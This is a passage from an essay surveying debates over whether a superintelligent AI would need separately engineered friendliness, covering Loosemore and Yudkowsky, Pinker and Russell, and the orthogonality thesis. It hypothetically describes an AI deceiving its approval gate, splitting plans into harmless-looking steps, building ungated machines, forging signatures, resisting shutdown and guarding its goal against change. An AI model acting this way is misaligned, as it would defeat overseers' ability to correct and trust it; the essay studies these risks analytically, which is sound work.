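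Bensinger doubted that the first route is a shortcut, even though an intelligent machine will have to learn language anyway. Meaning may be thousands of different problems with no single solution, and it may be messier than preference. To work out what a sentence means, a machine may need to know a lot about what the speaker believes and wants, so the first route may include much of the work of the second. He also thought that even a machine that understood an instruction would have dangerous leeway in how it carried it out. For example, a machine told to get a patient out of pain by morning may understand every word and still have to weigh the patient's pain against the risk of a stronger drug.

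Most of this shows only that the first route might be hard, and language models have since weakened Bensinger's doubts about understanding. But his distinction between knowing and caring doesn't depend on those doubts. A programmer who took the first route would still have to correctly connect the machine's understanding of an instruction to its choices.

### "Do what I mean" and checking code

Yudkowsky had considered connecting the two by having the AI check its code against what its programmers wanted. He warned that this could also go wrong, in a passage of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that Loosemore quotes. An AI that tried to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might increase it more by rewiring their brains than by improving the code. He added that programmers can also make mistakes when they try to write an instruction to "Do What I Mean".

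Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency would override everything else. Engineers could easily give efficiency a lower priority, so that the AI never skipped a check to save time.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different programs. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI maximises satisfaction and rewires brains because this produces the most satisfaction, with no separate rule about efficiency. In Loosemore's design, every plan has to pass a check. Rewiring the programmers is itself a plan, so a working check would stop it. Loosemore's design is better, and Yudkowsky's example is not an argument against it.

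But a gate can also have faults. Suppose the nanny must describe each plan to its programmers and wait for approval. If its final goal is still pleasure, it has a reason to describe the drips as a treatment that leaves every patient content. It might also divide the plan into 500 steps that each look harmless, or build a second machine without a gate. The programmers could forbid misleading descriptions, review the steps together and require permission for new machines, but they would then have to specify what counts as misleading, and to whom. A reliable gate may still be possible, but the nanny would have a reason to look for any gap the programmers left unless getting honest approval was also one of its goals.

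Loosemore had a fair answer to people who kept proposing such gaps. The disaster stories are supposed to show that AI could go wrong even after its makers have done their best to make it friendly. That includes installing any obvious safeguard, so nobody can leave out the checking code and then blame the disaster on the nature of superintelligence. Later, a critic objected that the stories were only illustrations, and that engineers could not expect to foresee every failure. Loosemore challenged his opponents to describe any failure that would get past an AI with a very large number of constraints. One opponent offered four, including an AI that ends moral disagreement by rewriting the minds of people with minority views. Loosemore complained that this opponent had not explained why a huge collection of constraints would suddenly disappear. The opponent answered that other constraints had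 outweighed them.

His answer does show that a story about an AI with no checks is weak evidence about an AI with good ones. Anyone who expects engineers' best efforts to fail needs to explain why the failures would get past those efforts, not just say that some failure always might. This supports the ordinary-engineering view but not the charge of incoherence, because designers would not need to install the checking code if a superintelligence were bound to do what they intended.

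## Definitions that build good judgement into intelligence

Hibbard and Loosemore both found it absurd to call a machine superintelligent if it would cover the galaxy with smiling faces or put everyone on a dopamine drip. Whether this is absurd depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Many AI researchers mean *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding effective means to any given goal. Critics often include common sense and the ability to weigh conflicting goals. On this broader definition, a machine that ruins everything else for the sake of one goal is not intelligent, however good it is at reaching that goal, so it cannot be superintelligent.

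### Scoring agents by the rewards they earn

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence mathematically, in the instrumental sense. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that intelligence is, broadly, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

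An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best guess is always one. An intelligent agent would eventually notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess.

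The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
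- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

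Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 1 and 2 bits. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. If an agent can expect a reward of 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.8 in the other, its score is

(1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.8) = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65

out of a possible 0.75. With the full set of environments, Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had paid off would beat it. AIXI has the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything, so Legg and Hutter offered a definition and not a practical test.

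In this scheme the reward comes from the environment. Suppose the simpler environment rewards the agent for keeping the plants in a greenhouse alive, and we replace it with an equally simple one that rewards the agent for killing them. If the agent's expected reward there is also 0.9, its score is still 0.65. The score reflects how much reward an agent can expect to earn, whatever the reward is for, so it doesn't measure whether one goal is wiser than another.

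Balancing several goals raises an agent's score on this measure if the reward depends on those goals. When the greenhouse agent is rewarded only for keeping the plants alive and the fuel bill low, ignoring the bill lowers its score. But sparing the neighbours' garden doesn't raise its score unless the reward depends on that too.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore complained that Legg and Hutter "brush aside the common usage" of the word "intelligence". He thought a definition should start from what seven billion intelligent human beings already do. He accepted that scientists may replace an everyday word with a more rigorous one, but only if the new version clarifies the old. He thought Legg and Hutter's definition did not, and merely allowed people to call a single-minded optimiser intelligent.

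This is a little unfair to two people who started from a survey of definitions, although experts' definitions don't quite reflect common usage. Common usage is also mixed. We call a swindler who empties pensioners' bank accounts intelligent, and we say that a brilliant surgeon who gambles away his house has no sense. Loosemore can fairly claim only that the everyday word sometimes includes good judgement.

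### Pinker's single-minded machine

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made probably the best-known case that a superintelligence would have good judgement by definition. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he considered an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns everything within reach into paper clips. He called such stories self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

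Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeated his reason for thinking that no such AI could exist. He argued that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He said the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means.

Pinker went further in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute conversation with Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. He pointed out that even stupid artefacts serve several goals at once. A car's designers want it to get from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He called a machine that pursued a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent" and suggested that nobody would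 give such a machine any power.

Pinker's own definition of intelligence makes this hard to defend. In both the 2018 article and the 2019 essay, he defined intelligence as the ability to find novel means to attain a goal, and added that the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He needed this distinction to answer people who fear that clever machines will want to dominate us. He argued that the desire to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate, and that a designed machine need not have it. By the same reasoning, an intelligent machine need not want to spare the town below the dam.

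Pinker could reply that intelligence lets a system balance the goals it has but doesn't determine what those goals are, and his later statements suggest that he meant this. In a debate on Aaronson's blog, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he explained that "attain a goal" was shorthand for attaining several goals that trade off against one another. He also gave the example of a basketball strategy that is intelligent if you are trying to win and stupid if you are trying to lose. By this standard, ignoring the town is stupid for a dam controller that has goals for both the town and the water level, but not for one that was given only the water level.

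Earlier in his conversation with Russell, Pinker applied the same distinction to real algorithms that learn from past decisions and repeat old inequities against women and minorities. He said that if we want to overcome those inequities, the trouble with such a system is not that it lacks intelligence but that "we've given it the wrong goal". The same explanation applies to the paper clip example.

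### Taking the word away

Russell responded by dropping the word "intelligent". He thought Pinker was using it to mean "always behaves as we would wish", and he agreed that such a machine would pose no problem. He called the machine in the stories a "superoptimizer" instead, and asked what would happen if people gave it the wrong objective.

If we agree to call the dam controller a powerful optimiser and never call it intelligent, it can still predict the rain, forge an engineer's signature and anticipate anyone who tries to take over the gates. The town still floods, because the danger came from the controller's skill at planning, which the new name doesn't change. A reader on LessWrong proposed a similar test when he advised Loosemore to write without the words "good", "benevolent" and "friendly" and see whether his arguments still made sense.

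Legg and Hutter had anticipated this argument. They wrote that their measure is meaningful whether or not anyone regards it as a measure of intelligence, because an agent that scored very highly would be an impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology. A reader who accepts Loosemore's definition of intelligence can therefore still worry about such an agent.

The definition doesn't save the engineers any work either. If "intelligent" includes having good judgement about people's interests, a developer who makes a machine much better at planning has made it only partly intelligent. He still has to make it give those interests the right weight, which believers in a separate problem call friendliness. Civil engineers likewise have to calculate loads, even though they talk simply about building bridges and not "bridges that don't fall down", as Russell said in a remark Pinker liked to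 quote.

Pinker conceded the main point when he told Russell that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace. His case then depends on whether such a machine is possible and whether anyone would build one and put it in charge of anything, and no longer on what "intelligence" means.

### One goal, many goals and the goals left out

Russell thought it was irrelevant whether a system has one goal or many, because it must combine them into a single ranking of possible futures to choose between them. The important question is whether people would rank those futures the same way. He expected any list of goals to leave things out. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

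He added that an optimiser will typically push anything its objective leaves out to an extreme, because doing so gains a little more of what the objective includes. Suppose a power company's controller divides 100 units of river water a day between its turbines and the old riverbed. Its objective covers electricity, turbine wear and flood risk. Each unit sent through the turbines earns 3 points for electricity and loses 1 for wear, and the flood risk is the same either way.

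all 100 units through the turbines: 100 × 2 = 200

20 units left in the riverbed: 80 × 2 = 160

The controller leaves the riverbed dry and kills the fish, even though it has weighed its three goals correctly and is not single-minded. If the company had added 50 points for leaving at least 20 units of water in the river, the second plan would have scored 210 and the fish would have lived.

This repair also shows that Russell's phrase "red herring" is too strong. He was right that many goals can be wrong in the same way as one, but a longer list leaves out fewer things, and he admitted that adding to the list reduces the risk. Pinker fairly complained that the frightening stories nearly always feature a machine with a single, very crude goal. Those stories are evidence about badly specified machines, and engineers would specify most machines better. But they would still leave something out,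 and the harm would depend on how much control the machine had.

### Whether anyone would put it in charge

Pinker also argued that no sensible society would empower such a machine. Engineers test things before they use them, and he reported in his 2019 essay that deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He complained that people who predict disaster ignore this record.

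Russell replied with a story about Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, who had told him that there was no real risk because only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising the number of clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when Russell asked why, said it had been the wrong objective.

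A large and sophisticated company had therefore done what LeCun thought only the extremely stupid would do. But the company noticed and changed the objective, as Pinker would have predicted. The episode counts against the claim that nobody would empower a machine with a bad objective, and gives some support to the ordinary-engineering view that people correct such mistakes in time. A system that chooses what people see on a website does not try to prevent its correction, so the episode is weak evidence about systems that could.

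Russell also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still sold it with an arithmetic error. To test a very capable AI, he argued, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and all the ways the system could use it. He still thought it not particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because he expected early warnings followed by either a solution or tight restrictions. His forecast was closer to Pinker's than their argument about the word "intelligence" suggests. Russell mainly objected to Pinker's view that describing such failures wasted clever people's time, because he thought engineers prevent failures by describing them first.

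### The claim behind the definition

The critic can give a better answer to the relabelling reply. He can say that his definition summarises a claim about the world, that a machine can't be competent outside a board game unless it can handle many goals at once, and that the definition was never meant to settle the question by itself. If that claim is true, nobody could build a "powerful optimiser" with only one goal, and relabelling it doesn't show otherwise.

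Pinker said something close to this in a second round of the debate, which Aaronson published in July 2022 as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. He denied that he was quibbling over a word. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and Superman's other abilities, he wrote, and would recognise it on sight, but no single physical mechanism provides them all. He thought the same was true of "superintelligence", because intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good for particular problems, and not a substance that a machine could keep gaining.

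Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, pointed out that Pinker had changed his claim. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, but the idea is coherent, unlike a square circle, because we would know one if we saw it. If superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine, then it is a coherent idea and the dispute is about whether people can build it. Aaronson saw nothing in physics to rule it out, since the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy had limited human intelligence, and neither limits a computer.

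His earlier test case, an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did but a thousand times faster, needed no definition of intelligence. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein believed that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another genius, proposed that the United States should threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to world government. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in nanoseconds.

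Einstein was extraordinarily good at physics but, in Pinker's opinion, had poor judgement about world affairs. This is a fair point against treating intelligence as a single quantity, but it damages the argument that a dangerous machine must have good judgement. If a man can combine great ability with poor judgement, a machine might too, and making it a thousand times faster would not improve its judgement.

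Pinker had a separate reason for doubting that such a machine would be very powerful. Science depends on experiments, which take time however fast the scientists think, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up discovery by as much. He told Stuart Russell that the complexity that stops us from foreseeing every failure would also stop a machine from outwitting everybody. This limit is real, but it would hold back a friendly machine as much as an unfriendly one, and a machine could do great damage without foreseeing everything.

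### What would count as evidence

"Handling many goals" can mean pursuing them as means to one end or valuing each for its own sake. Samuel's checkers program weighed its lead in pieces against its lead in available moves, though its only goal was to win. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would likewise have to manage its electricity supply, its suppliers and its reputation with the police. The real world surely demands this kind of balancing, and a machine that was bad at it would achieve little. The critic needs the stronger claim that a machine must also value what its owners value, even when doing so does not serve its other goals.

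Russell thought the fossil fuel industry already counted against that stronger claim. Borrowing an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis, he regarded the industry as a kind of machine that maximises profit. It has used the combined intelligence of a great many people and, in his view, has outwitted the rest of us. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. His explanation is probably the better history, but it also describes an objective that leaves out the damage, and that omission did not make the industry incompetent. The example is still weak evidence about machines, because an industry consists of people with many goals of their own.

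The history of AI since 2022 is mixed evidence. Pinker wrote that year that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except to show how well it could fake them. People now use its successors for both, and the same model can also write software and prove theorems. Ability has turned out to be much more general than he expected. But the most capable general systems so far are not much like the paper-clip machine, which has one crude goal and a great deal of computing power. Developers made these systems general by training them on an enormous range of human writing and then on many kinds of human demands.

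Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that we learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of AI developing a will to survive, seize resources and manipulate people. Pinker had made much the same complaint about machines with a lust for domination. Russell's worry does not depend on such a will. He expects an optimiser with almost any limited list of goals to seek more computing power and other resources because they help it achieve those goals.

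A more direct test would compare two systems of similar design, one trained only to maximise a shop's profit and the other trained to care about its customers and staff as well. The claim that competence requires many goals would gain support if the profit-maximiser regularly made less profit over several years, and lose support if it made as much or more. But a shopkeeper who cares only about profit may treat his customers very well while they can shop elsewhere, so researchers would also have to see what the profit-maximiser did once its customers had nowhere else to go.

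## Whether the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses

Loosemore and Pinker included good judgement in the meaning of "intelligence", and their opponents replied that a skilful planner is dangerous whatever we call it. But people who warn of the danger may be careless with the word too. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for danger relies on one sense of "intelligence" to show that people would lose control of a superintelligence and another to show that its goals might be bad.

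The claim about goals is the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed goals, a possible agent could sit almost anywhere on the graph. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to exclude only paradoxical cases, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent.

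They reconstruct the standard argument as follows.

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably. The first is plausible because we take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, imagining a mind like ours but far better at nearly everything. The second is plausible because Bostrom meant instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means, which can serve any goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument that there is no separate problem has the same fault when it uses "designed to do" in two senses.

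One might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might still affect its goals.

### Using one sense throughout

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument, first by using general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt its worth, so an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A defender of orthogonality who denies this would have to say that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones.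 Since people sometimes reflect, revise and act, Müller and Cannon think any of these answers would need substantial new arguments.

Müller and Cannon then try instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo is already superhuman at the board game Go, but it threatens nobody because it processes only the game. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it infers that it would play better if it got more electricity and computing power and got rid of anyone who might interfere. To infer this, it must consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon call this changing the "frame", the range of things that a problem-solver treats as relevant. A foot soldier works out how to carry out his orders and stay alive, while a general must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

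Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is broad enough to make a machine a threat to humanity's survival but narrow enough to stop it from questioning its goal. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it must be able to think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They say the standard argument also requires that it can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt her. They consider the line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't arbitrary.

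Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is really better than any other, so a machine reflecting on its goals would have nothing to discover. They object that people who warn of the risk neither state nor defend this assumption. The other is that a machine might see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. They allow that this is possible, but say that it needs a defence and that anyone who assumed it could discard the orthogonality thesis. This last claim is puzzling, because a superintelligence that understands morality perfectly and still pursues a terrible goal seems to be just what the thesis says is possible.

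### Judging a new goal by the old one

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise people could do something that it couldn't. He also accepts that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because an AI's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect and bases his case on what would happen when it did.

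Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paper clips is deciding whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It compares the two goals by how many paper clips would result from pursuing each. For example, suppose it can make 1,000 paper clips a day for 100 days, and it is deciding whether to change its goal after the first day.

keep the goal: 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 paper clips

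change the goal: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 paper clips

The machine judges the change by its current goal and keeps that goal, because changing it would mean 99,000 fewer paper clips. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because he might then join that team.

Häggström allows an exception for threats and bargains. A more powerful AI might read the paper-clip machine's code and order it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it finds if the machine refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if it obeys. The machine would agree because this leads to more paper clips. So a machine's final goal can change, but the machine uses its old goal to decide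 whether to change it.

Häggström responds to the point about the Go machine's supposedly forbidden thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider a proposition from being led to accept it. A more intelligent person can still consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. The Go machine can likewise consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a superintelligence will reject it. If it means more suffering in the world, the machine may accept the claim and carry on, because its goal doesn't include reducing suffering. On this account, the line that seemed arbitrary separates facts that affect winning from facts that don't.

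In a discussion of their paper with critics on LessWrong, Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to mean that a machine *cannot* consider that a world of pleasure might be better than a world of pain. A critic replied that the thesis puts no limits on what an agent can consider, only on what must motivate it. The critic seems to read Bostrom correctly, since he wrote about goals rather than thoughts.

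Another critic asked us to imagine being trapped in a simulation in which everyone else is an unconscious character. If white wins a game of Go, the real human race will go free, and if black wins, it will be tortured forever. Most of us would have no qualms about bribing black's player to lose, and wouldn't care that winning by better play is more honourable. We would be no less intelligent for it. The example shows that very single-minded thinking need not come from an inability to think more widely. It doesn't show that anyone could care about Go for its own sake, because it relies on our caring about the real people outside.

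### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question the rule that a rational agent protects its final goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that dropping one is instrumentally irrational. A machine that stops wanting paper clips will make fewer of them, but by then paper clips are no longer its goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

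In an online discussion of the paper, a critic described Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the critic argued, she is irrational when she decides, because she still wants a blue wall and knows her choice will prevent one.

Other critics thought the dispute depended on how the agent scores the future. If the paper-clip machine scores all 100 days by the goal it has now, changing the goal means a loss of 99,000 paper clips. If it scores each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, the missing paper clips don't count against the change. The critic is right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting never to fail at a goal she currently has. But by these critics' account, only an agent that looks ahead and scores the future by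 its present goal has this reason to keep that goal, so Häggström's mechanism needs an agent of that kind. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on any particular way of scoring outcomes, because it concerns only what instrumental rationality forbids.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to reach a more moderate result. He finds that even if we pick an agent's basic desires at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them. Like Häggström's view, this allows for exceptions. And even if a machine could drop its goal without being irrational, that would give it no reason to adopt a better one.

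### Invalid, or short of a defence?

The charge of equivocation is fair against anyone who defends the first premise by imagining a wise, human-like mind and the second by imagining a chess program. But it is easy to state the argument with one sense throughout:

1. People may build an AI so skilled at finding means to its goal, in the real world and not just in a game, that they could not control it.
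2. An AI with that much skill could have a final goal whose pursuit would destroy humanity.
3. So people may build an AI that they could not control and that would destroy humanity.

The second premise must mean that there is a realistic chance of such a goal in the kind of AI that people may build. The conclusion then follows. Müller and Cannon came close to this on LessWrong, where they restated the argument in a valid form and questioned a premise, asking whether a system could be both out of control and able to have any goal. A critic objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape control. Müller and Cannon replied that they had meant it definitely would, but conceded that the argument perhaps did not require this.

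The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't establish a realistic chance that AI systems will have bad goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That leaves open whether the AI systems people actually build will tend to have good goals or bad ones, since good goals could be very likely without being guaranteed.

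Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals, first for theoretical models such as AIXI and then for physically possible machines. When a LessWrong critic offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon, another participant replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a machine could do so and still keep them. But a machine would be no safer for never questioning its goal. Müller and Cannon mainly doubt that such a machine could cope with anything much wider than a game. Neither side can settle from definitions whether wider competence requires the ability to question one's goal.

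Two papers take opposite sides. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the orthogonality thesis by separating intelligence, the ability to optimise within a goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that engineers can build a very powerful system that has only one of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paper-clip story highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence in animals ever came without values. But those values were the animal's own and needn't benefit others, just as a fox's values don't benefit hens.

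The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, raises a stronger challenge. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a system with high general intelligence would normally acquire moral sensitivity, and nobody could easily remove it without damaging the system's other abilities. Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the best moral reasoner in the world, and even to write excellent ethics papers, without caring what it ought to do. This answer protects the thesis, but a claim about what is possible cannot refute Railton's suggestion about what will normally happen.

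### What it means that people change their goals

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals and revise them. Several LessWrong critics answered that people mostly revise their means. A man wants chocolate, reads how much fat it contains and changes his mind, because all along he wanted to be thin more than he wanted chocolate. Someone raised to make paper clips who stops when she leaves home may only ever have wanted to please her parents. Dung similarly suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning.

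This answer explains many cases, but it can become true by definition. If we call a goal "final" only when no amount of reflection would change it, then nobody ever revises a final goal. Häggström ran into this difficulty when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paper-clip machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. He replied that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had the goal of maximising paper clips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. Häggström later admitted that this reply was a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of the paper-clip kind are possible.

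His other explanation is that people lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any. They try out different lives until something suits them, and other people easily influence them along the way. This seems closer to the truth about humans. Our motives conflict, and much of our reflection is weighing one against another. Someone who gives up a well-paid job after seeing the harm it does was probably already capable of sympathy with the people it harmed. Applying that sympathy to the job through reflection is a real use of intelligence, but it doesn't show that reflection would produce sympathy in a mind that had none.

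Dung repeats Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helps people see through an evil ideology. It may well have helped these scientists, but they were reasoning from ordinary human sympathies, and many of them were Jewish and had strong reason to oppose the regime whatever they thought about ethics.

So the human evidence doesn't show that intelligence by itself revises goals, or that an AI would be like the paper-clip machine, whose single goal is perfectly clear to it. Müller remarked on LessWrong that those who picture AI as purely instrumental need to explain how this fits the machines people are actually building. If an AI had many conflicting motives and no final goal that it could identify, it might revise its aims much as we do, and we could conclude little about the result from Häggström's argument.

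### Whether moral facts would help

Häggström's argument could also fail if morality is objective. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström points out that realism would make a superintelligence moral only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truth and knowing it compelled the agent to act on it. He calls this combination of three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paper-clip machine will discover that its goal is wrong and give it up. He is sceptical but does not claim to have refuted it.

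The link between knowing and acting is the weakest part of the argument. *Moral internalism* is the view that making a moral judgement necessarily motivates one to act on it. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41), but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

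Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paper clips. A strict internalist will say that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, because a sincere judgement would have motivated it not to kill. But he can accept that such a machine is possible, just as he can accept that a professor of ethics might be callous and immoral. On this view, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't imply that intelligence will produce one.

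Häggström treats what remains as a matter of probability. If we put the risk of catastrophe at 10% when the Tall Order is false and zero when it is true, a 30% chance that it is true lowers the overall risk to 7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why he thinks uncertainty about moral realism weakens the argument for danger without defeating it. He also explains that it may be too generous to assume there is no risk if the Tall Order is true.

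### Where reflection might lead

Suppose Müller and Cannon are right, and general intelligence brings reflection that changes an AI's final goal. Even then, a machine that follows the moral truth is friendly only if the moral truth is good for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers that it ought to create as much pleasure as possible. It would have a strong reason to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would go to pleasure. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments for human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

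If there is no moral truth, or the machine doesn't find it, reflection could lead it to almost any conclusion. On LessWrong, Müller and Cannon said they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random. A critic replied that this was not enough, since AIs might systematically conclude that humans were evil for enslaving them. Even people who reflect on the same situation can reach opposite conclusions. Müller and Cannon describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. Another critic said a parent might equally decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and play to win.

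Even if orthogonality fails, AI might not be much safer. The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* denies that a crude goal such as making paper clips would survive open-ended reflection, but accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values. Reflection might also come too late. One of Müller and Cannon's critics joked that a machine obsessed with Go might finally notice that Go doesn't matter, but only 30 million years after destroying all life.

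Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order that it would always settle in the same place. There might instead be a moderate number of places to settle, some good for people and some not. Designers would then have less choice of goals, but would still have to find out which starting goals lead to good ones.

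This picture gives little support to the view that friendliness needs no work of its own. If reflection can lead a machine to abandon a bad goal, it may also lead it to abandon a good one. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts something like this, arguing that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Someone who relies on reflection to correct the designers' mistakes therefore can't also count on the machine to do what the designers intended. He could reply that the designers should make it reflect well, but they would then have to work out what reflecting well is and how to build a machine that does it.

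## Whether trained systems count as designed

Most of the machines discussed so far had a program or a goal that somebody wrote down. Samuel listed the features that his checkers program measured, and the nanny's programmers gave it the goal of making people happy. But no one wrote the part of a language model that determines its output, so it is not obvious how much of its behaviour anyone designed.

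### What developers write and what training finds

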